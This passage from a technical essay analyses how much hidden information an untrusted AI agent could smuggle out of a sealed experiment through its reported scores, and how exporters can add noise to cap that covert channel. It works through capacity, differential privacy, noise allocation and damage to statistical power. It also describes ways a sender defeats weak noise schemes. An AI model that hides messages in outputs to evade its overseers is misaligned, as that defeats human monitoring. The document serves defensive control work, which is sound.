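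The derivation of the Gaussian formula already proved the first half. *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (Shomorony and Avestimehr, 2012) gives a short proof of the second. Suppose the shifts are Gaussian and the noise has any shape with variance σ². The receiver can estimate the shift by scaling down the noisy number, with a mean square error of Pσ²/(P + σ²). Its remaining uncertainty about the shift is therefore at most the entropy of a Gaussian with this variance. Subtracting that uncertainty from the entropy of the shift leaves at least ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits.

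Keeping the shape of the noise distribution secret does not help the exporter either. Shomorony and Avestimehr cite an earlier result that random Gaussian codes, decoded by picking the closest match, reach the Gaussian rate whatever shape the noise has, so the sender only has to know the variance.

Noise of other shapes leaks more because its effective width is smaller. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives upper and lower limits on capacity for noise of any shape, using the noise's entropy and variance. The table shows these limits for two common alternatives, with σ² equal to P.

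| Shape of noise | Effective width | Bits per number when σ² = P |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.13σ | 0.50 |
| Laplace | 3.84σ | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Uniform | 3.46σ | 0.64 to 0.75 |

Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, is common in differential privacy. It leaks more than Gaussian noise of the same variance, and proportionally more as the noise increases. When the noise is much larger than the changes the sender can make, the leak approaches 1.44 × P/σ² bits, twice the Gaussian figure. An owner who uses the Gaussian formula to set Laplace noise could underestimate a small leak by half.

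Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between two limits, is worse. Stapmanns, Eilers and colleagues (2025), in *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel*, analyse it for a sender that must stay within a fixed range. Let r be the width of the sender's range divided by the width of the noise. When r is a whole number, the capacity is

C = log₂(r + 1)

For other values of r, the capacity lies on a straight line between the figures for the whole numbers on either side.

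Suppose the exporter adds a random amount between −10 and +10 points to a score from 0 to 100. The noise is 20 points wide, so r is 5 and the capacity is log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Gaussian noise with the same variance would allow at most 2.4 bits. The more serious problem is that the 2.6 bits arrive without errors. Six scores spaced 20 points apart produce outputs that never overlap, so the receiver can always tell which one the sender reported, even without a long code.

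When uniform noise is wider than the sender's range, r is less than 1 and the capacity is r bits. Doubling the width of the noise then halves the capacity, whereas doubling the width of Gaussian noise cuts it to about a quarter. If a sender can move a score by one point either way and the limit is 0.01 bits per score, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, while uniform noise has to run from −100 to +100, a standard deviation of about 58 points.

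Uniform noise does so badly because it has sharp edges. If the sender always picks either the lowest or the highest value in its range, most noisy outputs could have come from either one. But 1% of them fall beyond the edge of the noise around one value, so they must have come from the other.

A mechanism that leaks little on average can therefore still fail completely in a few cases. Ngo, Östman and Graell i Amat (2024), in *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy*, studied this weakness when people add noise to their own data before sharing it. They proved that a cap on mutual information alone gives only a weak guarantee of differential privacy. By their formula, a channel capped at 0.01 bits can still reveal with certainty, about 2% of the time, that the input was one particular value and not another. Gaussian noise with the same cap did much better in their calculations. They advise against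 designing a mechanism around mutual information alone, though they use it to show that Gaussian noise is the best additive noise under mean-square limits.

The case for Gaussian noise is weaker when the sender faces other limits. Shomorony and Avestimehr mention a channel whose input can take only two values, where the noise that minimises capacity is discrete. An exporter that knew exactly which few values the sender could use might therefore do better with non-Gaussian noise. The advantage is probably small when the noise is heavy, and it depends on the sender having no other values to use, so Gaussian noise is the safer default.

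### Adding up over a whole export

If the exporter adds independent noise to each of n numbers, and the sender can vary each one to the same extent, the whole export carries at most nC bits, where C is the most one number can carry. Linking the numbers together, as a code does, cannot raise this limit. Links make the outputs more predictable as a set, so their joint entropy is at most the sum of their separate entropies, while the entropies of the independent noise add exactly. The limit also holds if the sender sees earlier noisy results before producing later ones.

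The noise must be drawn independently for each score. If an exporter's owner adds the same random amount to all four scores in the table to keep the differences between models exact, the receiver can use those differences too. If each score can take 32 values, the three differences from the baseline can carry 15 bits without error, however large the shared noise is.

For a total limit of B bits, the formula turns round to give the noise:

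σ = √P ÷ √(2^(2B/n) − 1)

When B is much smaller than n, this is close to 0.85 × √(nP/B), so the required noise grows with the square root of the number of results. The table lists the noise as a multiple of s and uses P = s², which means the sender can shift each result by about one standard error.

| Numbers exported | Noise for 10 bits in all | Noise for 1 bit in all | Noise for 0.1 bits in all |
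|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 27 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 85 | 270 | 850 |

To limit 1,000 numbers to a total of 10 bits, the noise must be about 8.5 standard errors. For an accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point, that is 8.5 points, twice variant A's lead over the baseline. This noise leaves only about 1.4% of each result's statistical information, too little for all but a few experiments. Exporting 100 numbers instead of 1,000 would reduce the required noise to 2.6 standard errors, so leaving out results nobody needs is one of the easiest ways to reduce the leak.

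Small exports are much easier to protect, especially if neither the sender nor the receiver can work out the sampling error, which then counts as noise. With P = s², the sampling error limits each score to about half a bit, and four scores to about 2 bits, before the exporter adds any noise. It makes almost no difference for 1,000 numbers, reducing the required noise only from 8.46 to 8.40 standard errors.

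Since the limit applies to the total, forty weekly tables of 25 numbers count as 1,000 numbers if the same payload would stay useful over that whole period. An owner who sets a new limit of 10 bits for each table allows 400 bits in all, more than enough for a 256-bit key.

### Dividing noise among unequal results

The sender can often vary some results more than others. The exporter's owner may then want to know how to divide a fixed amount of noise among the results to minimize the total leak.

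The best solution comes from work on side channels, which are physical traces such as a chip's power consumption that reveal what it is computing. Woo, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection*, look for the cheapest way to hide a secret key by adding noise to those traces. They model each point where the chip leaks as a separate Gaussian channel, with signal power Pᵢ, existing noise Zᵢ and added noise Nᵢ. Then they minimise the sum of the capacities for a fixed total of added noise. At the minimum, every channel that receives any noise satisfies

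1/(Nᵢ + Zᵢ) − 1/(Nᵢ + Zᵢ + Pᵢ) = ν

where ν is the same number for all of them. The left-hand side is proportional to the number of bits that a little more noise would save on that channel. If one channel had a higher value than another, moving some noise to it would reduce the total leak.

In this example, the sender knows the sampling error in two exported scores, so Z is zero for both. The sender can move the first score by one point and the second by three, so P₁ = 1 and P₂ = 9. The exporter has a total noise variance of 20 squared points to divide between them.

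| How the exporter divides the noise | Variance on each score | Leak from each, in bits | Total leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 and 10 | 0.069 and 0.463 | 0.532 |
| In proportion to P | 2 and 18 | 0.292 and 0.292 | 0.585 |
| In proportion to √P | 5 and 15 | 0.132 and 0.339 | 0.471 |
| By the optimal formula | 5.6 and 14.4 | 0.118 and 0.351 | 0.469 |

The optimal division puts more noise on the score with more room to move, but not enough to equalise the two leaks. Dividing the variance equally between the scores would take a total of about 23.5 to do as well, so the optimal division needs 15% less variance. Equalising the leaks is worse than dividing the variance equally. Dividing it in proportion to √P is almost as good as the optimal division, becomes exactly right as the noise gets very heavy, and requires no equation solving.

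Woo and colleagues found savings of a similar size. In simulations with 100 leakage points of unequal power, halving the average mutual information took 18% to 22% less noise power than it did with the noise divided evenly. These savings are useful but modest, and they depend on how unequal the results are.

Existing noise can change the answer more sharply. Suppose the first score also has hidden sampling error with a variance of 4, while the second has none. The formula then assigns all the added noise to the second score until that noise reaches a variance of about 9.7, and adds noise to the first score only beyond that point.

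The formula needs adjusting before it is used on experimental results. On a chip, a unit of noise uses the same amount of electricity wherever it is added. In an experiment, noise reduces precision, and one point of noise does far more harm to a result with a standard error of 0.2 points than to one with a standard error of 5. It therefore makes more sense to measure both the noise and how far the sender can shift a result in that result's own standard errors. If the sender can shift every result by about one standard error, all the values of P are equal, and the best division is the same noise ratio for every result. Uneven noise is worthwhile mainly when some results are harder to check than others, such as the outcome of a training run that is too expensive to repeat.

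The chip also does not react to the noise, whereas a dishonest sender may. This difference does not matter if separate checks limit how far each result can be shifted, because the sender will use the full range allowed for every result. But if the only check is on the total size of the shifts across all results, the sender can concentrate them on the results with the least noise. For that case, Ngo and colleagues proved that the best defence is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance on every number.

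## Setting the noise by differential privacy

An exporter's owner can also set the noise using differential privacy's standard formulas, which require ε and the sensitivity. The sensitivity is the most that one protected unit can change the exported value. The amount of noise therefore depends heavily on whether the protected unit is a single data record or everything the sender controls.

### From sensitivity to noise

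The Laplace mechanism adds Laplace noise, whose probability density at a distance x from zero is proportional to e^(−x/b). The scale b sets the spread, and the standard deviation is √2 × b, or 1.41b. For a result with sensitivity Δ, the mechanism uses

b = Δ/ε

This works because changing one unit moves the true value by at most Δ, so the distance between the true value and any given output also changes by at most Δ. The density at that output then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

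In the table of scores, swapping one of the 1,600 test questions changes an accuracy by at most 0.0625 points. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09 points, which is negligible beside a standard error of one point. Larger datasets need less noise. *Lecture 3*, a set of Boston University course slides, gives the example of using a million records to estimate the share of patients with a disease. At ε = 1, the Laplace formula puts the published share within 0.000003 of the true one with 95% probability.

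The sensitivity must be finite. Sarwate and colleagues point out that no mechanism can give a useful private average of unbounded values, because one extreme record could change the average by any amount. Accuracies are bounded, but running times and training losses may not be. If they aren't, the exporter has to clip them by replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range.

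The Gaussian mechanism can't meet the strict guarantee, since the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in their tails. It meets only the looser version, the one with δ. Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, give the standard formula, which holds when ε and δ are both below 1:

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε

With δ at one in 100,000, σ is 4.8Δ/ε, more than three times the standard deviation of Laplace noise at the same ε. But Gaussian noise can be smaller when one unit affects many exported numbers. The Laplace mechanism measures sensitivity as the sum of the changes one unit can make to the numbers, while the Gaussian mechanism uses the square root of the sum of their squares. If one unit can change each of 100 numbers by 1, the two sensitivities are 100 and 10. At ε = 0.5, the noise on each number then has a standard deviation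 of 283 with the Laplace mechanism and 97 with the Gaussian. With this δ, Gaussian noise is smaller than Laplace noise when one unit can change about 12 or more numbers by 1 each.

The usual advice on δ is meant for protecting many people's records. Sarwate and colleagues note that a mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n, where n is the number of records, so practitioners set δ far below 1/n. An exporter guarding against a single sender has only one payload to protect and could reasonably accept a larger δ. Raising δ to 1/1,000 reduces the Gaussian noise by about a fifth.

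Neither shape is optimal for privacy. For one release under strict ε-privacy, the least noisy choice is a staircase-shaped distribution, and for very many releases it is an irregular, spiky one. Sarwate and colleagues add that if noise is measured by its mean square, the best shape approaches a Gaussian as the sensitivity becomes small compared with the noise. An exporter that adds heavy noise to many numbers meets this condition, so Gaussian noise is a sensible default here too.

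### Post-processing and composition

Differential privacy survives post-processing, meaning that no calculation on a released value can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the unreleased data. The exporter can therefore round a noisy score to one decimal place, or report 103% as 100%, without a new privacy analysis. The guarantee also holds regardless of the receiver's skill or computing power.

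Under composition, when several results are released, each with its own independent noise, their values of ε add up, so four numbers at ε = 0.25 give a total ε of 1. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove that limits on information about a record also add up, much as capacities do.

This rule fails when a program reuses noise. In one of Cuff and Yu's examples, a program releases a secret scrambled with a random key, and then releases the key. Either release alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone with both can recover it completely. The rule still holds when a program chooses each release based on the earlier ones, as long as every new release meets its own limit given what is already public.

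Privacy losses do not add across releases about separate groups of records. If no test question appears in more than one model's draw, each question affects only one score, so a table of four scores with ε = 1 each has ε = 1 for every question. The table gives less protection against the sender. The sender can alter all four scores, so the total ε for the payload is at least 4.

### From ε to bits

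For any output, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two versions of the data. Strict differential privacy keeps this figure between −ε and ε for every output. Its average over the outputs is a standard measure of how different two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and so cannot exceed ε either. The mutual information between a record and the output is at most the largest such divergence between two possible values of the record. Cuff and Yu use this argument, with a sharper estimate for small ε, to prove that

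I(one record; output | all other records) ≤ min(ε, ε²) nats

A nat is 1.44 bits. The bar means the receiver already knows every other record, and the limit holds for any distribution of the data. Cuff and Yu also give the tightest possible limit on the divergence, which simplifies to ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, this is 0.46 nats, or 0.67 bits.

The actual leak is smaller still, because a receiver compares an output's probability with its average over all possible inputs, not with its probability under the most different input. For any output, the probabilities under different inputs all lie within a factor of e^ε of each other, and the leak is greatest when each probability is at one end of that range. Choosing the proportion at each end that maximizes the leak gives a ceiling of m − 1 − ln m nats, where m = ε/(1 − e^(−ε)). At ε = 1 the ceiling is 0.18 bits.

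| ε | Simple limit, in bits | Tight divergence limit, in bits | Highest possible leak, in bits | Best chance of guessing a yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 95% |

The last column assumes that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The receiver's best chance of guessing a one-bit signal correctly is then e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so the owner can choose ε by deciding what chance to accept. An owner who accepts 56% needs a total ε of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, across everything the sender exports. Sarwate and colleagues call the choice of parameters arguably the most important challenge for practitioners, and describe recent work on setting them according to the risk of a successful attack.

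Adding up values of ε can greatly exaggerate the average leak. Suppose the exporter releases 100 numbers, each with independent noise that gives ε = 0.1 against anything the sender can do to that number. The total ε is 10, which by itself only limits the leak to 9.7 bits. But each number leaks at most 0.0018 bits, and bits also add up, so all 100 leak at most 0.18 bits. For long exports it is better to count bits directly. Privacy researchers handle the same problem with "privacy accountants", which track the whole distribution of the log ratio instead of only its largest value.

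### Why a low average leak does not imply privacy

A limit on ε implies a limit on bits, but the reverse is false. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) shows this with two examples. In one, a single input produces unusual outputs but almost never occurs, so the mutual information is close to zero although ε can be arbitrarily large. Using capacity instead of mutual information avoids this weakness.

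Their other example shows that a low capacity doesn't guarantee differential privacy either. A program has 1,000 possible inputs and never reports the true one, but picks evenly among the other 999. Each output rules out one input with certainty, so the ratio of probabilities is infinite and no finite ε applies. Yet the capacity is log₂(1,000/999), or 0.0014 bits.

A rare output that rules out one possibility in 1,000 is usually harmless, but other rare outputs may not be. Suppose a faulty exporter releases the exact table of four scores once in a million times, and random numbers otherwise. On average it leaks about 0.00002 bits of the 20-bit table, but when the fault occurs the receiver gets all 20 bits. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) explain in *Differential Privacy* that an output with a tiny probability barely affects the average, even if it reveals a great deal. Under the looser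 form of differential privacy, the faulty exporter has a δ of about one in a million.

Cuff and Yu show that if the output reveals at most t nats about any record, whatever the distribution of the data, then changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most √(2t). For a leak of 0.01 bits, this bound is about 0.12. A limit of 0.01 bits is strict by the standards of covert channels, but a δ of 0.12 is thousands of times larger than privacy engineers usually accept.

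The strict guarantee is useful for long secrets. The 2011 paper measures how much an output improves an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try, and proves that ε-privacy multiplies the chance for one protected unit by at most e^ε. If the unit is everything the sender controls and the payload is a random 128-bit key, a total ε of 10 raises the receiver's chance from one in 2¹²⁸ to at most about 22,000 in 2¹²⁸. By contrast, Fano's inequality allowed a chance of up to 9% for an average leak of 10 bits.

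### Protecting one record or the whole payload

Suppose an experiment reports the mean of 10,000 values, each between 0 and 1, and the exporter uses Laplace noise at ε = 1. One record can change the mean by at most 0.0001, so record-level protection needs noise with a scale of 0.0001.

A sender that controls every record can put the mean anywhere between 0 and 1. Laplace noise of scale b has an effective width of 2e × b, or 5.44b, which is 0.00054 here. The ratio of widths from the previous section gives

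log₂(1 + 1/0.00054) ≈ 10.8 bits

A number that satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1 can still carry nearly 11 bits of payload. The guarantee holds for each record separately, but ε grows in proportion to the number of records changed, so it reaches 10,000 when all 10,000 records change.

Payload-level protection treats the whole mean as one unit. Its sensitivity is 1, so the noise has a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4, which is larger than the range of possible results. If the records are yes/no answers split about evenly, this noisy mean is a worse estimate than a single randomly chosen record published without noise.

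The table shows intermediate cases for the same yes/no data, where the standard error s is 0.005. The noise ratio k is the noise's standard deviation divided by s, and the retained share, 1/(1 + k²), is the fraction of the result's statistical information left after noise is added. The last column gives the most that could leak if the sender were in fact free to report any mean.

| Protected unit | Sensitivity | Noise ratio k | Retained share | Leak if the sender can report any mean |
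|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 10.8 bits |
| 100 records | 0.01 | 2.8 | 11% | 4.3 bits |
| Any shift within two standard errors | 0.02 | 5.7 | 3% | 3.4 bits |
| The whole mean | 1 | 283 | 0.001% | 0.2 bits |

The third row applies when re-runs before release limit the sender to shifts of at most 2s in either direction. The lowest and highest possible reports then differ by 4s, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 4s and a standard deviation of 5.7s. For an accuracy with a standard error of one point, that standard deviation is 5.7 points, more than variant A's four-point lead over the baseline. Large effects can still be detected, but the noise greatly reduces the power of any test.

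Capacity calculations give a lower noise requirement here than differential privacy does. A sender that reports only the two ends of its 4s window gets about 0.13 bits through this Laplace noise. Gaussian noise of 4.5s would limit any sender confined to the window to the same amount. The gap widens when more numbers are exported. To keep a total ε of 1 over four scores, the exporter must give each score ε = 0.25, which means Laplace noise of 23s. A total ε of 1 allows a leak of at most 0.18 bits, and Gaussian noise of 7.9s on each score is enough to keep the whole table within that limit.

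The extra Laplace noise guarantees a limit on how much every output can reveal, whereas the capacity figure limits only the average. It may be worth adding when one revealing release would do serious harm. For most exports, Gaussian noise set by capacity looks like the better choice, because its very revealing outputs are very rare.

### Who trusts whom

NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* uses the term "central model" for the usual arrangement, in which the curator is honest and the reader is curious. This model assumes that the curator will not look at the data, share it or lose it to hackers.

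The local model removes the trusted curator. Each person adds noise to their own data before handing it over, so the total noise is much larger. NIST's example is Apple's system for estimating emoji popularity, which gives useful results only for the most popular emojis. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes the adversary in this model as the curator, who is assumed to always try to breach privacy.

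In both models, the people who supply the data want their secrets kept, but in a sealed experiment the supplier is the sender, who wants the payload to get out. This undermines record-level protection in two ways.

First, the records may all depend on the same secret. Cuff and Yu give the example of a database in which every entry holds the same random bit. Noise set to hide one record is far too small to hide whether the mean is 0 or 1, so the receiver learns the bit. The privacy limit still holds, because a receiver who already knew all the other records would learn nothing new. Independent records don't leak a secret this way, but a dishonest sender has no reason to keep them independent.

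The assumed sensitivity may also be wrong. A sensitivity of 0.0001 is correct only if the reported number really is the mean of 10,000 records. A sender that does the arithmetic itself could instead report 1 when one particular record is a yes and 0 when it is a no. The sensitivity is then 1, and noise with a scale of 0.0001 does not protect that record. Either a trusted program must compute the mean from the stored records, or the exporter must clip the reported number to a fixed range and use the full width of the range as the sensitivity, which requires no trust in the sender.

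Payload-level protection resembles what Cuff and Yu discuss as "free-lunch privacy", which requires every pair of possible datasets to produce similar outputs. They point out that such outputs are of little use, because at ε = 1 nobody can learn more than one nat from them about anything, including the true result. An exporter has the same problem if the sender can invent any number. Checking the sender's work first relaxes the requirement, because only reports that could pass as the same honest result then need to look alike after noise. Results many standard errors apart can remain distinguishable.

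### An advertising system that limits a covert channel

*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for web advertising that uses privacy noise to limit what an untrusted AI model can leak. The model runs in a visitor's browser and guesses the visitor's seniority and job function, and their employer's size and industry. Advertisers receive only these four labels. The vendor replaces the model every week, and a website's owner cannot inspect it, so the design assumes that an update could be malicious.

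The model runs in a part of the browser with no network access and can communicate only by passing labels to a small trusted program. This program checks that each label is on an approved list, adds noise, and sends the labels on at most once per website per week. The model corresponds to the sender and the program to the exporter, with labels in place of numbers.

Labels need a different kind of noise, called randomised response. Survey researchers developed it for embarrassing questions. The respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. A respondent therefore says yes with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

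With C possible labels, the trusted program reports the true one with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + C − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random, each with probability q = (1 − p)/(C − 1). Since p/q = e^ε, this satisfies ε-differential privacy for the label.

The proof of the leakage limit is short. Whatever label the model chooses, the uncertainty that the noise adds is the same, because the output probabilities are always one p and C − 1 copies of q. The uncertainty of the output as a whole is at most log₂ C, reached when all labels are equally common. The capacity for one label is the difference:

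log₂ C − H(p, q, …, q)

The noise on the four labels is independent, so their capacities add.

For employer size, C is 4 and ε is 3. Since e³ is 20.1, p is 20.1/23.1, or 0.870, and each q is 0.0433. The entropy is 0.870 × log₂(1/0.870) + 3 × 0.0433 × log₂(1/0.0433), or 0.175 + 0.589 = 0.76 bits. Subtracting this from log₂ 4 = 2 leaves 1.24 bits, the figure Tiwari and colleagues report.

| Label | Possible values | Chance of reporting the true label at ε = 3 | Capacity at ε = 2 | Capacity at ε = 3 | Capacity at ε = 4 |
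|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 4 | 87% | 0.68 | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Seniority | 5 | 83% | 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| Job function | 10 | 69% | 0.59 | 1.45 | 2.29 |
| Industry | 20 | 51% | 0.41 | 1.26 | 2.40 |
| Total | | | 2.4 bits | 5.3 bits | 8.1 bits |

At ε = 3, at most 5.3 bits leave per website per week, compared with 12 bits for four labels without noise. The total ε is 12, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 160,000, and Tiwari and colleagues call this weak formal privacy. Noise can still more than halve the capacity of a covert channel at a setting that gives one person little formal protection. Cuff and Yu's limit for converting ε to bits would not have shown this reduction, because it gives 3.9 bits per label and nearly 16 in total, more than the labels carry without noise.

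Tiwari and colleagues calculate that an 18-bit browser fingerprint, enough to help recognise a visitor elsewhere, would take more than three weeks to leak through one website. That is slow for tracking, but at that rate, 5.3 bits a week, 276 bits would leak in a year, which is more than a 256-bit key contains.

The multi-week figures are also flawed, because they add up weekly limits even though the noise is reused. To stop observers from averaging away the noise, the trusted program draws it once for each label and stores the result. A given true label then always produces the same reported one, as long as the visitor's identifier and the program's stored secret stay the same. Suppose there are two labels and the program reports the true one 90% of the time. With fresh noise, two weeks carry at most 1.06 bits. With reused noise, a sender that chooses its labels evenly can get 1.27 bits through,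 because the receiver also learns whether the two labels were the same. Over many weeks, the receiver could work out what most labels turn into. The 5.3-bit limit therefore holds for a single week, but over a longer period the only safe weekly limit is the 12 bits that the labels can carry without noise.

The bound also covers only the labels. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that timing side channels remain, but argue that these could reach anyone outside only through the trusted program. They derived the leakage limit mathematically and did not test it against a malicious model.

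For AI experiments, the design suits categorical results, such as whether a model passed or failed a safety test. The noise is less of a problem for advertisers than it would be for a researcher, because advertisers look at many visitors together and can correct for the known error rate. At ε = 3 with five labels, this correction increases the variance of an estimated share about 1.6 times. A researcher who reads a single verdict has no other results to average it with. At ε = 3, a pass/fail verdict is wrong about 5% of the time and still carries up to 0.72 bits of information. Reducing that to 0.01 bits would make the verdict wrong about 44% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

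## Checking whether small effects and significance tests survive

After choosing a noise level, an exporter's owner still needs to know what readers can learn from the results. Before the experiment starts, the owner can calculate both how much information will leak and how much the noise will damage the science, using only the noise ratio k, which is the size of the noise in standard errors.

### Bits leaked and information kept

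Statisticians measure the information in an estimate as one divided by its variance, so twice as many test questions give twice as much information. A score with standard error s has variance s². The exporter's noise adds k²s², for a total of (1 + k²)s², and the retained share of the information is

η = 1/(1 + k²)

At k = 1, η is one half, so the noisy score is as precise as an exact score on half as many questions.

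No published source appears to set this share against the number of bits leaked, so the following calculation is original. Write the sender's room to move as P = m × s². If the sender can shift a result by about one standard error, m is 1, and if it can shift it by two, m is 4. The noise variance σ² is k²s², so P/σ² equals m/k². Since 1/k² equals η/(1 − η), the Gaussian capacity formula becomes

C = ½ log₂(1 + m × η/(1 − η))

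The standard error cancels out, so for a given m, large and small experiments face the same trade-off. When η is small, C is close to 0.72 × m × η bits, so halving the bits leaked also halves the information kept.

This limits how much scientific information can be exported for a given leak. With m = 1 and a limit of B bits for the whole export, the retained shares of all the numbers add up to at most about 1.4 × B. A limit of 10 bits therefore allows the equivalent of about 14 noise-free results, whether the exporter releases 100 numbers or 1,000. If all 1,000 were repeated measurements of the same thing, averaging them inside the sealed environment and exporting only the average would be far better.

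### A two-point difference under noise

Suppose two models have accuracies near 80% and truly differ by two percentage points. The experiment is large enough to detect the difference 80% of the time, which takes about 6,300 questions per model if each model gets its own random sample of questions. Each score then has a standard error of about half a point. The sender can shift a score by one standard error, so m is 1.

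| Noise ratio k | Bits per number | Retained share | Power | False positives if the analyst ignores the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit from noise | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 80% | 71% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 51% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 10% | 14% | 54% |
| 8.5 | 0.01 | 1.4% | 6% | 82% |

Without noise, the true difference is 2.8 times its standard error. Noise multiplies the standard error by √(1 + k²), so at k = 1 the true difference is 1.98 standard errors. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so the test detects the effect about half the time. At k = 8.5 the power is 6%, barely above the 5% an analyst would get by declaring 5% of results significant at random.

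The few significant results that remain are also misleading. At k = 3, a measured difference must reach 4.4 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is more than double the true difference of two points. At k = 8.5, about 18% of the significant results point in the wrong direction.

The last column applies when an analyst uses the ordinary standard error and ignores the noise the exporter added. At k = 3, such an analyst would find a significant difference 54% of the time between two equally good models and 67% of the time between the models that differ by two points, so the test hardly distinguishes the two cases.

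Large effects are more likely to survive the noise. The smallest difference the same experiment can detect with 80% power is 2.8 points at k = 1, 6.3 points at k = 3, and 17 points at k = 8.5. An owner can find this threshold for any experiment by multiplying its noise-free detectable difference by √(1 + k²).

The only way to improve the tradeoff is to reduce m by giving the sender less freedom. The next table keeps the leak at 0.01 bits per number and varies that freedom.

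| How far the sender can shift a score | m | Noise ratio needed | Retained share | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 4 | 17 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1 standard error | 1 | 8.5 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 0.3 standard errors | 0.1 | 2.7 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.1 standard errors | 0.01 | 0.85 | 58% | 57% |

A trusted program that re-marks the stored answers can do better. If it allows for only two disputed answers in 6,300, the sender can shift the score by only 0.03 points, or 0.06 standard errors. Adding noise of about half a standard error limits the leak to 0.01 bits, and the test keeps 70% power. This limit applies only to leaks through changes to the reported score, not through the agent's influence on the true accuracy.

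### Error bars in AI evaluations

Many AI evaluations start with less than 80% power. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared the question-level results of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that fits most benchmarks. When two models answer the same N questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy.

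The standard error is 2.2 points for an accuracy of 50% on 500 questions, the size of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Even without added noise, a test would have about 14% power to detect a two-point difference, similar to the k = 3 row of the power table. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,900 questions. Wang notes that leading benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and one has fewer than 100.

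*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. It found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. These gaps would not survive much added noise, but they were already too uncertain to rely on.

Better design can recover a lot of precision. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models with 50% accuracy. If each model answers different questions, the difference between their scores has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Giving both models the same questions lowers this to 8 points, because the luck of drawing easy or hard questions largely cancels out. If each model also answers every question many times and the analyst averages the results, 2 to 4 points are enough.

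The gain from testing both models on the same questions depends on how often the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the fact that questions both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. If the models disagree on a share d of n questions, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(d/n). Detecting a two-point difference between two versions of a model takes about 980 questions if they disagree on 5% of them. If they disagree on 25%, it takes 4,900, the same number as under Wang's rule.

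The exporter can easily destroy this advantage by adding noise to each score separately. Suppose the two versions that disagree on 5% of 980 questions both have accuracies near 50%, so each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the exporter adds independent noise of 1.6 points to each score, the noise does not cancel in the difference, and power falls from 80% to 13%. If a trusted program instead calculates the difference inside the sealed environment, the standard error of that difference is only 0.7 points. The exporter can then add 0.7 points of noise to that one number, which gives a power of 51%. The leak stays at half a bit only if the checks inside limit the sender to shifts of about 0.7 points in the difference.

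All these figures assume that the owner knows s, which evaluators often underestimate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied benchmarks whose questions share sources, such as variants of one maths problem. The score on 100 problems varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates. The ordinary formula, which treats every question as independent, gave about 3.4 points in both cases.

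Evaluations that use an AI model as the judge have a similar problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that in applications to safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt wording.

Underestimating s harms security as well as science. With Qiu's ten templates, for example, an exporter might add 3.4 points of noise, believing that k is 1. But honest re-runs on fresh templates vary by 9.2 points, so a checker has to tolerate shifts of about that size. The leak can then reach 1.5 bits per number instead of the 0.5 the owner expected.

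Earlier results can supply a better estimate of s. On SWE-bench Verified, scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks varied by 7.1 points. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to predict how much this variation would change when the tasks came from fewer software projects. The prediction was within 3% for a typical new submission, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. An owner who estimates s this way can set the amount of noise before the untrusted agent produces anything.

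### How the damage changes with the size of the experiment

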